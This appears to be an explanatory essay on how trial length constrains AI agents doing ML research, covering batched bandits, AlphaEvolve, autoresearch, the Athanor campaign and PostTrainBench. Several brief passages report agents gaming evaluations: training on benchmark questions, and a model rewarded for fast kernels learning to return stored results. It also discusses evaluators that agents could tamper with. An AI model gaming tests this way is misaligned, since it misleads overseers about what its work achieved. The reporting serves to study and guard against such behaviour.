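Medical researchers face an extreme version of this problem. They treat patients in groups and use the results from one group to plan the next, so a clinical trial may have only two or three rounds. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, asked how much this costs when there are two treatments. In their method, each group gets both treatments equally often until a statistical test shows that one is better, and everyone after that gets the better one. If the test is still inconclusive before the last group, that whole group gets the treatment with the higher average so far. With *T* patients and *M* groups, the worst-case regret grows roughly as

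$$T^{1/(2-2^{1-M})}$$

For a million patients, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this gives the following values.

| Number of rounds | Approximate worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| One per patient | 1,000 |

The second round cuts the regret by a factor of 100, and rounds after the fourth reduce it only slightly. The number of rounds needed to match a fully sequential search grows extremely slowly, as log log *T*.

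Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended this to any number of options. After each round, their method drops the options that are probably worse than the best one. They also proved that adjusting the round sizes as results come in hardly improves on fixing them in advance. In a simulation with three options and 50,000 trials, four rounds came close to a standard method that updated after every result. Their formula for the sizes would end those four rounds after about 320, 5,700, 24,300 and 50,000 trials. The first round is small because nobody yet knows which options are bad.

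To take full advantage of large differences between options, a search needs more rounds, and the number grows as log *T*, which is around 14 for a million trials. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a method that reaches the best possible regret, up to a constant factor, in a logarithmic number of rounds. *Batched Thompson Sampling* (2021) shows that Thompson sampling, an algorithm from 1933, can run in about log log *T* rounds on average.

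A hyperparameter sweep resembles these problems. The options are known at the start, testing one doesn't change the others, and repeated tests reduce the noise. A team with plenty of machines can therefore do a good sweep in three or four rounds, and ending poor runs early would reduce the compute needed. But if each trial takes thirty days, the team can run only one round a month, and must wait another month to get even the large improvement from the second round.

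Regret fits medicine better than research because it counts every poor choice along the way, and patients suffer if they get the worse treatment. A researcher mostly cares about the best recipe at the end, and a failed trial only wastes compute. This makes wide parallel searches more attractive in research than the regret formulas suggest.

### Why research may need more rounds

Many options in research exist only because of earlier results, whereas in a bandit problem all the options exist from the start. Nobody can fine-tune a checkpoint before someone has trained it, and an engineer often finds a program's next bottleneck only after fixing the current one.

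A simple model shows the difference. Suppose a project needs *L* improvements, and the team can only look for each one after it has found the one before. In every round it runs *k* trials, each with probability *p* of finding the next improvement. The expected time for the whole project is

$$\frac{L\,\tau}{1-(1-p)^k}$$

With ten improvements, eight machines and a 10% chance per trial, the project takes about 17.6 rounds. That is about an hour and a half with five-minute trials, 35 hours with two-hour trials and 17 months with thirty-day trials. Ten times as many machines would reduce it to about ten rounds, the minimum for any number of machines, so the project would still take ten months with thirty-day trials.

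Real projects fall somewhere between a sweep and this chain, because researchers can sometimes combine improvements found at the same time. Zhou and colleagues recorded both patterns in the Athanor campaign, where four agents worked in parallel and shared their results. The agents fetched checkpoints from one another 57 times, and ideas moved between them within hours. The best checkpoint trained by one agent alone scored 61.7, while merging the weights of several agents' checkpoints raised the score to 65.5. After hour 21 of the 104-hour campaign, every new best checkpoint combined the work of several agents.

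The final recipe had four stages, including reinforcement learning on an earlier checkpoint and rounds of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Two agents did the self-distillation separately, and averaging their results gave the final model. Agents produced the components in parallel, but each stage had to wait for the one before it. Zhou and colleagues ran only one campaign, with no comparison in which the agents worked alone with the same resources, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from sharing.

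Each result took about two hours, so the campaign had time for about 52 rounds in its 104 hours. If each result had taken a day, the campaign would have had time for only four rounds, one for each stage of the recipe, and the agents could not have redone a stage after seeing its result.

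## What have AI agents achieved where a trial takes seconds or minutes?

With five-minute trials, the Athanor campaign would have completed its 52 rounds in about four hours instead of 104. Many of the best-known results from research agents come from loops with trials about that short. Agents have written a better kernel than a group of human experts did, made a small model's training code run many times faster, and improved training recipes overnight, unattended. Most of these gains came from small changes to existing human-written code, and they can have little effect on a large training run. For example, a much faster kernel cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by only 1%.

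### How AlphaEvolve finds faster code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves a program by writing many variants of it and building on the best ones. It needs some starting code and an evaluator, a program that checks, runs and scores each variant. In each cycle, a prompt sampler assembles a prompt for two Gemini language models, which write new variants. Gemini Flash, the faster model, explores a wide range of ideas, and the more powerful Gemini Pro adds deeper suggestions. After the evaluator scores the variants, a database stores them, and an evolutionary algorithm picks promising programs from it for the next prompt.

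One of AlphaEvolve's first results was a kernel that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. The agent found a better way to split the multiplication into smaller pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Together, these two figures show how much of the training time the kernel had taken up. If *f* is that share and the new kernel runs 1.23 times as fast as the old one, then

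$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{1.23}\right)=0.01$$

and *f* is about 5.3%. (If "23% faster" means that the kernel takes 23% less time, *f* is 4.3%.) Even a kernel that took no time at all would have shortened training by only about 5%. Saving 1% is still worthwhile, because in a 60-day run it frees the whole cluster for about 14 hours.

A quick test of a kernel comes close to measuring its real benefit, because a kernel that is faster in the test should also be faster in the training run if the chips and matrix sizes are the same. A better score from a tiny language model is much weaker evidence of how a large one will perform.

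AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention by up to 32.5%. According to Google DeepMind, kernel optimisation now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. An engineer can check a kernel in minutes, so most of those weeks must have been decision time, which an agent can shorten.

The same loop works on mathematical problems whose answers a computer can check. Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems and needed only hours to set up most of them. Even with a fast and exact evaluator, AlphaEvolve beat the best known solution in only 20% of cases and matched it in about 75%.

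In May 2026, Google DeepMind listed later uses of AlphaEvolve. The agent cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%, and its suggestions for compilers reduced the storage that software needs by nearly 9%. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models and improve the model's quality. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, used it to train and run its models of atomic forces about four times as fast. These speedups are far larger than Gemini's 1%, probably because engineers had put much less work into the original code. Google DeepMind doesn't describe the starting code or say how many trials each search needed, so it is hard to tell how much the agent contributed.

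### Speeding up the training of a small model

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test that the company runs on each new Claude model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. According to Anthropic, a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

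Each speedup the model finds in this test also shortens its later trials. If the original code took an hour, a version 52 times as fast would take 69 seconds.

The human figure is for a much smaller speedup, so it doesn't show how long a person would need to reach 52-fold, or whether anyone could. The speedup also depends on how inefficient the original code was, and an engineer would be very unlikely to find a 52-fold speedup in code that a team had spent years improving. The comparison between Claude models is more informative because they all took the same test, although Anthropic was measuring its own products.

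*RE-Bench*, a 2024 benchmark by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, shows how the advantage of agents can depend on the time available. It gave human experts and AI agents the same seven machine learning tasks, each with a starting solution, a machine with one to six GPUs and a way to score progress. On a task to optimise a kernel, both language models in the study, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found solutions that beat those of all nine experts who tried it.

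Across all seven tasks, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

Most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero, but the agents submitted them more than ten times as fast as the experts did, and the comparison used the best of several attempts. Even if only 5% of an agent's attempts succeed, 100 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. This works only because the task scores every attempt automatically, so nobody has to read the roughly 95 failures. Wijk and colleagues point out that their tasks had clearer objectives and shorter feedback loops than real research engineering, so their results may overstate how much of that work agents could do. Both models are about two years old, but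 the same caution applies to newer results on similar tasks.

### Five-minute trials overnight

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, published a much simpler loop in *autoresearch* (2026). The agent may edit only one file, which contains the network, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) and the training loop. A second file prepares the data and scores the model, and a person writes the agent's instructions in a third.

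To test each change, the agent trains a small language model for five minutes on one GPU. The score is the number of bits per byte the model needs to encode text it hasn't trained on, and a lower score means better predictions. The agent keeps the change if the score improves, discards it if not, and then tries another. This allows about 12 trials an hour, or 100 in a night.

The fixed time makes very different changes comparable, since a larger network gets no extra minutes. It also makes the result depend on the hardware, and Karpathy warns that people with different machines can't compare their scores.

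The widely quoted results come from a longer run. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster. Karpathy's own account, as relayed in gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), gives the same four figures as approximations. The agent tested its changes on a 12-layer version of nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small language models. The changes that worked also helped a 24-layer version, whose "time to GPT-2" fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The leaderboard in Karpathy's *nanochat* confirms the starting point, listing a record of 2.02 hours from 4 March 2026. A 12-layer run takes about five minutes, so 700 runs would take about 58 hours one after another. Either "two days" is a little short, or the agent ran some trials at the same time.

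The logged sessions of the simpler version were much smaller. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* gives 89 trials for one session and 126 for another. Both began at 0.9979 bits per byte. The shorter session ended at 0.9773, a reduction of 2.1%, and the longer one at 0.9697, a reduction of 2.8%. The longer session's report on GitHub confirms the 0.9697. At 12 trials an hour, 126 trials take 10.5 hours, the length that adlrocha's *Auto-research* gives for one of the logged sessions.

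In the longer run, the agent kept about one change in 35, or roughly one improvement every three hours at five minutes per trial.

After hundreds of trials on the same validation text, an agent may keep changes that only help with that text, a concern raised in one reply to the session report. The result on the 24-layer model partly addresses this concern because the leaderboard uses a different measure. "Time to GPT-2" is how long eight GPUs take to train a model that outperforms OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on CORE, a set of language tasks. Changes that had only fitted the validation text would probably not have shortened this time. However, a model at GPT-2's level is still tiny, and many gains at that scale disappear in much larger models.

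Some of the changes an agent keeps don't help, because random error can make a useless change look like an improvement. Another reply to the session report quotes Karpathy's note that one of the agent's findings, a longer learning-rate warm-up, did not reproduce. Prime Intellect, a company that ran its own agents on a similar task, checked for such changes by removing each component of the final recipe in turn. In one recipe, removing the harmful parts and adjusting some settings saved about 20 training steps. These checks took only about 5% of the company's runs.

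The loop has worked on other code too. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, said in a post on X reported by Kahn that 37 overnight experiments had improved one of the company's internal models by 19%. Willison (2026) reports that Lütke then used a variant of the loop on Liquid, Shopify's software for filling in web page templates. The agent's changes had to pass the existing tests and improve a speed benchmark, and Liquid became 53% faster at its main job.

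### Is this just hyperparameter tuning?

Many critics said that Karpathy had reinvented older methods. Researchers have automated the search for good settings for years, under the name AutoML, and one Hacker News commenter argued that Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method, would have found most of the agent's changes faster. In the same discussion, Karpathy conceded that the agent's work tends to resemble hyperparameter tuning unless its instructions are more specific. He then described a second round in which he told the agent to take ideas from a related project. It wrote new parts for the network as well as tuning the settings, and the time to GPT-2 fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours, bringing the total reduction over the two rounds to 18%. The agent's best ideas in the second round may have come from that project, but it coded and tested them itself.

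Another commenter worried that five-minute runs favor changes that help early in training but limit the model later, in ways the agent would never see. Karpathy's two-hour runs would have exposed some of these changes, but a change whose harm appears only after several days of training would still pass.

### Ten agents and 1,197 trials

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled version of this loop on three tasks. Several agents worked at once, each specialising in one part of the recipe, such as the optimiser or the data. They read a shared record of earlier trials, including the failures. No human chose or repaired any trial during the search.

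| Task | What a trial runs | Trials | Kept | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf: predict text with a model that fits in 16 MB | Up to 10 minutes of training on eight GPUs, then up to 10 minutes of evaluation | 900 | 36 | Bits per byte from 1.0810 to 1.0722, 0.81% lower |
| NanoChat-D12: raise the CORE score of a 12-layer model | One pretraining run with a fixed time limit | 200 | 5 | Score from 0.1618 to 0.2244, 38.7% higher |
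| CIFAR-10 Airbench96: train an image classifier to 96% accuracy quickly | Training runs of about 26 seconds each | 97 | 4 | Time from 26.36 to 25.15 seconds, 4.6% lower |

The large gain on NanoChat-D12 probably reflects the starting recipe more than the agents' ability. One agent noticed that the model's attention code was slow and replaced it. Later agents used the spare time to train on more text, raising the setting that controls the amount of text from 12 to 130. The first increase accounted for about half of the total gain. A better attention kernel seems unlikely to free enough time for that much more text, so the original recipe may have left much of its time limit unused. On Parameter Golf, the agents started from a public record that other people had already worked hard to improve, and they gained less than 1%.

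The time limits in the table understate the latency. One agent working alone on Parameter Golf completed 2.26 trials an hour, or one every 26.5 minutes. Training and evaluation could take at most 20 of those minutes, so at least 6.5 went to queueing, logging and the agent's work. Ten specialists working in parallel completed 18 trials an hour, about eight times as many.

Of the 1,197 trials, 45 improved the best score and 592 ran properly without improving it. The other 560 failed because they crashed, took too long, produced a file that was too large or missed the accuracy target. Some failures were useful. On Parameter Golf, one change scored well but exceeded the size limit by 2,056 bytes. The shared record included that figure, and a later trial made room for the change and kept it.

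To test how much the agents learned from the record, Ning and colleagues repeated the first 200 Parameter Golf trials with the same recipe and specialist roles, but showed the agents only the current best score. The agents with the full record found 16 improvements, while those without it found 3, none of them in the last 125 trials. The agents without the record also exceeded the time limit for evaluation on 61.5% of trials, against 19% with it, because they kept repeating a mistake that they couldn't see. Ning and colleagues ran each version only once, but the large difference suggests that quick results are much less useful when agents can't use them to choose the next trial.

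### Is speed the reason these loops succeed?

These loops share other features that may matter as much as speed. A person chooses a single score before the search starts. The agent cannot change the code that measures the score, or at least is not allowed to. The agent also works on a small piece of code. Karpathy's training code had 630 lines, according to Kahn, while the code for a leading model is far larger.

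Because these features occur together, the results above can't separate their effects. Wijk and colleagues mention clear objectives and short feedback loops together. The Athanor agents made good progress with a fixed score and two-hour trials, so trials don't have to take minutes. Speed also isn't enough by itself. Ning and colleagues consider their loop a poor fit for questions whose evidence is subjective or impossible to check automatically, however fast the answers arrive.

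An evaluator that agents cannot tamper with matters more as trials get faster, because each extra trial is another chance to find a flaw in the test. Li and colleagues rewarded a model for fast kernels, and it learned to return stored results. Ning and colleagues guard against such tricks by measuring every score outside the code that the agents can edit. Karpathy's version protects the scoring file mainly by instructing the agent not to edit it, and he suggests running the agent with permission checks turned off.

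The limited search space might also explain why agents mostly find modest improvements. METR (2026) classified all 77 records in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026. Four records credit an AI agent alongside a human, and METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate. Recent human records were similar, and four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. One of the agents also found that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which people had missed.

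METR's data suggest that short trials don't rule out deep ideas. The third record introduced Muon, an optimiser that developers later used to train large models such as Kimi K2. But shallow and moderate changes together produced about 21 of the 31-fold total speedup, so an agent that only finds such changes can still be very useful. The contest may overstate the agents' ability, because their training data probably included some of its ideas and it has no record of their failed attempts. More recently, CLS (2026) claimed in *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system* that a single system had set records on the speedrun, nanochat and kernel benchmarks, but the claim is preliminary and comes from the system's developers.

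The agent's ability also makes a large difference. Anthropic gave two models the same task, with the same metric and evaluator, and one achieved a 3-fold speedup while the other achieved a 52-fold speedup.

Shorter trials let an agent find improvements sooner. Karpathy's agent kept one change in 35 and so found an improvement about every three hours. If it kept the same share of changes, a single machine would need about three days per improvement with two-hour trials and nearly three years with thirty-day trials.

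## How do agents work when each trial takes hours?

Agents deal with two-hour trials by running several at once, sharing what they find and combining methods that already work. The best-documented example is the Athanor campaign, in which four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 post-trained a language model with four billion weights for 104 hours. Zhou and colleagues gave each agent a server with eight GPUs and a one-sentence instruction to raise the model's score on a suite of six tasks as high as possible. The resulting model matched the version its vendor had released.

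The agents could train on public data, on problems they generated and on their own models' answers, but they couldn't call or download a stronger model to act as a teacher. They got no research advice, only working starter code for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and merging models. With its default settings, this code alone raised the base model's score from 16.1 to 36.4.

### How good was the result?

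The agents could see their scores on the development suite. The held-out suite tested the same six abilities with different questions, and the agents didn't know it existed.

| Model | Development suite | Held-out suite |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| Agents' final model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Vendor's standard release | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| Vendor's hybrid release | 73.3 | 50.6 |
| Vendor's reasoning release | 80.5 | 63.0 |

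After the campaign, Zhou and colleagues tested the agents' model and the standard release with longer answers allowed, and the differences were within the margin of error on both suites. Under the campaign's shorter limits, the agents' model scored slightly lower, at 66.1 against 66.4 and 46.7 against 48.0, but these differences are also too small to tell which model is better.

The averages match because a large lead on one task makes up for deficits on others. The agents' model scored 95.6 to the vendor's 81.8 on a text game that requires many steps, but 63.0 to the vendor's 79.5 on logic puzzles. Without the game, the agents' model would have trailed by 1.8 points on the development suite and 1.2 on the held-out suite, and by about four on both under the campaign's shorter limits. The ban on teachers also didn't exclude the influence of stronger models, which had written much of the public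 data that the agents used.

The campaign cost about $11,800. GPU time at rental prices made up $10,800 of this, and the agents' own inference cost only $1,074.

### Where the time went

The four agents spent 87% of their combined 416 hours waiting for jobs. They worked for about 9% of the time, and only 3.6%, or 15 hours, went to reasoning about results and deciding what to do next. A typical turn of agent work took 4 seconds, while a reinforcement-learning trial took about two hours. An agent uses no tokens while it waits, which helps explain the small inference bill.

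A faster agent would have changed very little, because GPUs sat idle waiting for an agent less than 1% of the available hours. Jobs occupied the GPUs 93% of the time: 54% for training, 22% for evaluation and 17% for generating answers to train on.

Better engineering could have saved more time. The GPUs were computing for only about 75% of the available hours, according to their utilisation readings. In reinforcement learning, for example, every GPU has to wait until the longest answer in the batch is complete. Jobs would have finished about 19% sooner if they had computed for the whole time they held the GPUs.

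### Running jobs in the background

In the Athanor system, the command that starts a job returns immediately. A separate service queues the job, assigns GPUs to it and keeps it running even if the agent's session ends. Meanwhile, the agent can read earlier results or start other jobs. When the job finishes, the service wakes the agent by sending it a message with the result.

Background jobs kept the machines busy, and the team requested 255 full evaluations, or one every 24 minutes on average. An agent that starts a second trial before the first finishes can't use the first result to design the second. So background jobs raise throughput, but the number of sequential rounds stays at about 52.

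The agents had two ways to get results sooner. One was merging, which averages the weights of existing models and needs no training. A merge takes only as long as its evaluation, about 26 minutes, so agents can run nearly five times as many rounds of merges as of reinforcement-learning trials in the same time. The other was to check a job before it finished, by writing a small program to watch the training log and wake the agent when a particular line appeared.

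One of the campaign's most useful discoveries came from such a program. The evaluation used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token, on five of the six tasks. At hour 10, Agent 3 read the answers that its first fine-tuned model had failed to finish and found that many had got stuck repeating themselves. It tried reinforcement learning, but an early check after 25 training steps showed that the model still got stuck just as often. The training used answers generated by choosing at random among the likely tokens. Such answers rarely get stuck, so the training had little effect on the problem.

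Within minutes, the agent wrote code that used greedy decoding for a quarter of the training answers. An answer that got stuck would score zero and rank below the other answers to the same problem. The agent stopped the old job, which had run for 2 hours and 40 minutes. In the next early check, the number of stuck answers fell from 86 to 18, and by hour 16 the score on the full suite had risen from 49.7 to 57.3. The agent had also rebuilt its set of training problems, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from each change. The other three agents copied the code within hours.

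### One recipe, chosen in the first hour

Apart from changes like this one, the agents mostly reused known methods, choosing which to combine, in what order, and whose checkpoint to start from. For the first 16 hours, they read one another's files but didn't share checkpoints. The operator then told them that only the team's best model would count, and 56 seconds later one of them fetched a teammate's checkpoint.

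The agents tried few different kinds of data. Within the first hour, all four had chosen the same public collection of reasoning examples as their main source, and it made up 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture. None of them compared it with another source under otherwise identical conditions. The agents looked at 43 of the 447 datasets in the pool and used 27.

At hour 36, Agent 3 noticed that every model depended on this one collection and trained a new model from scratch on other data. Ten hours later, the new model was stuck near 55, while the team's best was near 62. Merging the two lowered the score on logic, so the agent abandoned the new model. A second alternative, trained on shorter examples, also scored lower and lasted only one round of experiments.

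The alternatives may not have gotten a fair test. Agent 3's original model had scored 49.7 at hour 10 and 57.3 at hour 16, so the new one was not clearly behind where the original had been at the same stage, although the new one also benefited from what the agents had learned by then. When trials are slow, a new approach has to compete against one that has already had days of improvement, and it needs many hours of GPU time to catch up.

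The agents were better at using quick checks to avoid slow trials. At hour 95, Agent 1 considered training on short correct solutions to large logic puzzles. It first searched the existing answers from the team's models, found very few such solutions, and dropped the idea without training anything. But the agents rarely checked whether the answers in their training data were correct. One of them noticed that some answers looked like noise and planned a filter, but never ran it.

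### Lucky scores and dearer gains

On the second day, the agents noticed in their records that their best single scores were too high, and they began re-evaluating their best candidates. About 80 of the 255 full evaluations were repeats. One of Agent 3's merged models first scored 64.6 but averaged 64.0 over four evaluations, the same as the single score of a variant it had seemed to beat. The campaign's highest single score was 66.9, while the team's final model averaged 66.1.

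By the end, the differences between candidates were too small for the evaluations to measure reliably. The final choice was between two models that differed by 0.01 points on the development suite. The rejected model scored 0.5 points higher on the held-out suite, though that difference is also within the noise.

Each extra point also became much more expensive.

| Development score | Total spent by then | Approximate cost per point since the previous row |
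|---|---|---|
| About 50 | $1,100 | $30 |
| About 60 | $2,400 | $130 |
| 66.1 | $10,300 | $1,300 |

The gain in the first row is measured from the base model's score of 16.1, and the starter code alone would have produced much of it. The team reached a score of 60 within the first day. The operator had extended the campaign from 72 to 144 hours, but ended it after 104 hours because the best score had risen by less than a point in the previous day.

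Zhou and colleagues attribute the slowdown mainly to too little variety in the agents' ideas. In the last two days, no step towards the final model used new training data. The agents merged closely related models and trained them on the models' own answers. The first round of this self-distillation added one point, and later rounds changed the score by at most 0.2 points.

Model size doesn't seem to have been the limit, because the vendor's reasoning release has the same number of weights and scored 80.5, although the vendor had its own larger models to learn from. Four copies of one model probably produce similar ideas, and a mix of different models might have explored more. Nobody has repeated the campaign, with the same agents or different ones, so its results may not be typical.

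### One GPU and ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much less to work with. Each agent had ten hours on a single GPU to improve one small base model on one benchmark, and had to write all its own training code. The study used four base models and seven benchmarks.

In March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 across all combinations. The untrained models averaged 7.5, and their developers' official releases averaged 51.1. By the time of *TrainExplorer* (2026), the leading general-purpose agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached 36.2. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers correctly, so most of the progress so far may be the easier part.

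Ten hours is enough for only a few trials, so one bad decision can use up most of the time. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 began training a model to write code on about 203,000 examples. The job timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when it was only 38% complete. At that speed, it would have needed nearly 15 hours, which the agent could have worked out within minutes of starting. The agent then trained on 20,000 examples and scored 28.7%, and later on 30,000 and scored 37.3%.

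Many agents also stopped long before the deadline. Two of them usually finished within two to three hours, and Rank and colleagues abandoned a test with a 20-hour limit because agents often stopped before ten hours. Runs that lasted longer tended to score higher. These agents had time for more trials and didn't use it, so the delay wasn't their main problem.

They also explored as little as the Athanor agents did. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and only some of the Claude agents added reinforcement learning. Some agents cheated. An automated judge flagged Claude Opus 4.6 for training on benchmark questions, or material derived from them, 12 times in 84 runs. In the Athanor campaign, software removed overlapping examples from the data before the agents could use them, and the scoring ran outside the agents' reach.

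Both benchmarks concern text. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026) extends the idea to eight tasks with multimodal models, which also handle data such as images. Like the Athanor campaign, it gives agents feedback during development and tests their finished models separately.

### Learning more from each trial

If a team can't run more rounds, it can try to learn more from each one. One way is to read the model's answers as well as its score, which is how Agent 3 discovered the repetition problem. Another is to change only one thing at a time, so the result shows whether that change helped.

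*TrainExplorer* describes a system of agents that works on the PostTrainBench tasks. A planning agent first consults a library of more than 300 papers and lists training strategies that might suit the task. In each trial, other agents change only one part of the training process and compare the result with the earlier version. The system scored 39.0, while Claude Code running the same language model without these additions scored 31.7. The system changed its training method or data source between consecutive runs 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code.

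The researchers also removed each feature in turn, using the smallest base model.

| Version of the system | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both features | 37.8 |
| Without changing one part at a time | 34.2 |
| Without planning from the literature | 32.5 |

Planning seems to have mattered more than isolating each change, but the differences may not be reliable. In the original PostTrainBench results, the standard deviation between repeated runs of one agent was often around two points and reached 4.5. The system also chooses its final model with the same evaluator that gives the final score, which favours models that happen to suit that evaluator's questions.

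Developers can also train the agent to do this work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce many post-training tasks, so that developers can record agents working on them and train a model on the recordings.

Changing one thing at a time fails when one change depends on another. Suppose that a new way of representing the data does nothing by itself but makes a better training objective possible. Testing each change alone would reject both. Testing them only together would show whether the pair helps, but not whether both changes are needed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DAGLoop*, built an agent system for this situation. It first writes down what each change should achieve and which other changes it needs. It then tests the change by comparing two versions, both of which include everything the change depends on. If *C*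 is the set of changes already in place and *f* is the score, the effect of adding change *i* is

$$\delta_{i|C} = f(C \cup \{i\}) - f(C)$$

Suppose the baseline scores 50 and a version with two changes scores 60. If the first change alone scores 40, the second adds 20 points, but if the first alone scores 70, the second takes away 10. The two original scores fit both cases, so the system also has to run the version with only the first change.

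When a change only prepares for a later one, the system checks whether the change works but doesn't require it to improve the score. One task was to speed up a database operation that matches rows from two tables. The system built a new index and confirmed that it worked correctly. With the index in place, it tested looking up several rows at once, which cut the time from 0.030 to 0.019 seconds. The original program took 75.8 seconds, so almost all of the improvement seems to have come from the index.

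Wang and colleagues tested the system on the 36 tasks of AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems. With the language model GLM-5.2, the system averaged 0.646, compared with 0.583 for Terminus-2, a general-purpose agent using the same model. The system did better on 19 tasks, worse on 10 and equally well on 7.

This is weak evidence that the method helps with slow trials. Two tasks on which Terminus-2 scored almost zero account for about three quarters of the difference in the averages. Most of the tasks involve making programs faster or smaller, and many of those programs run in under a second. Six tasks appear to involve training or adapting a model, and on those the system won two, lost three and tied one. In one of the losses, on choosing training data for instruction following, it scored 0.618 and Terminus-2 scored 0.858. Wang and colleagues also compared one selected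 result per task for their system with the average of two runs for Terminus-2, which favours their system.

They also turned off the benchmark's time limits, so the comparison doesn't count the time the extra tests took. With slow trials, that time would matter. Testing a chain of four changes takes five runs, because each version serves as the comparison for the next. If each run takes two hours, doing them one after another takes ten. If all five versions already existed, a team with enough machines could run them at the same time and get all the answers in one two-hour round. The system described in *DAGLoop* benefits less from extra machines, because it tests and improves each change before it builds the next one on top.

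## Can a small, quick experiment predict the result of a large, slow one?

A small experiment can often predict the result of a large one if it closely resembles the large one and the researcher wants a good setting or a ranking of options rather than an exact score. In one well-known case, researchers tuned the settings of a language model with 40 million weights and copied them to a model with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model.

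Researchers can get an early indication of a result in several ways. They can stop the weakest runs in a sweep before they finish, extend a run's loss curve to estimate its final loss, fit a trend across models of increasing size, or design models so that the best settings stay the same at every size. They can also ask a language model to predict the result without running the experiment. Some of these methods shorten the wait, while others mainly free up machines.

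### Stopping weak runs early

Many settings in a hyperparameter sweep are poor, and a short run is often enough to identify them. Successive halving trains every setting briefly, drops the worst, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one is left. The original version drops half each time, but *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) suggests keeping only the best third or quarter.

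Suppose a team wants to compare 81 settings, and a full run of each takes 36 hours on one eight-GPU server, as Hugging Face's small test runs did. If the team keeps the best third after each round and saves checkpoints so that runs can resume, the search goes as follows.

| Round | Settings in training | Training each has had by the end | Server time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 27 minutes | 36 hours |
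| 2 | 27 | 80 minutes | 24 hours |
| 3 | 9 | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| 4 | 3 | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 5 | 1 | 36 hours | 24 hours |

The successive halving search takes 5.5 days on one server, while training all 81 settings in full would take about four months. With nine servers, the search takes about 41 hours instead of 13.5 days, and the team has a shortlist of three after a little over nine hours. With 81 servers, both methods take 36 hours, because the winner still has to finish its run. Successive halving with that many servers still saves a lot of compute, but it saves time only if the team acts on the shortlist.

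The method works only if the early ranking resembles the final one. Li, Jamieson and colleagues show that if two settings will end with losses of 2.40 and 2.50, an early comparison is certain to be right only when each run is within 0.05 of its final loss. Runs often separate sooner, but settings that end close together need more training to tell apart, and a setting that starts slowly and finishes well may be dropped.

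A team with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between many short runs and a few long ones. Hyperband avoids the choice by running successive halving several times, varying the number of settings and the length of the first round. In the example that Li, Jamieson and colleagues give, the searches start with 81, 27, 9, 6 and 5 settings, and the first round lasts 1/81, 1/27, 1/9, 1/3 and all of a full run. On the single server above, the five searches would take 26 days instead of 5.5, but they would reduce the risk of dropping a good setting because of a misleading early loss.

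In their main experiment, Li, Jamieson and colleagues tuned eight settings of a small image classifier on three datasets, and Hyperband found good settings more than 20 times as fast as random search. But on two of the datasets, repeating only the search with the shortest first round did much better than everything else, so the searches with longer first rounds weren't needed. On a simpler network for recognising handwritten digits, a search with a slightly longer first round was best.

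Hyperband also has a weakness in long searches because, as *DEHB* (2021) points out, it picks settings at random and doesn't learn from those it has already tried. On the third image dataset, Hyperband lost to a method that learned from earlier results and also stopped weak runs early.

Successive halving also leaves servers idle. In the nine-server example, six are idle in round 4 and eight in round 5. The asynchronous version has no rounds, so no setting has to wait for the slowest run in one. Whenever a server becomes free, the scheduler looks for a setting that ranks in the best third of those with the same amount of training, and trains it for longer. If there is none, it starts a new setting, so the servers stay busy. But the scheduler promotes some settings by mistake, because the best of the first three is promoted even if most of the later ones turn out to be better.

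### Extending a learning curve

A learning curve shows how a model's loss falls as training goes on. Successive halving uses only the latest point, but the shape of the curve also helps to predict where it will end. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, used the formula

$$L(D) = L_0 + A\,D^{-\gamma}$$

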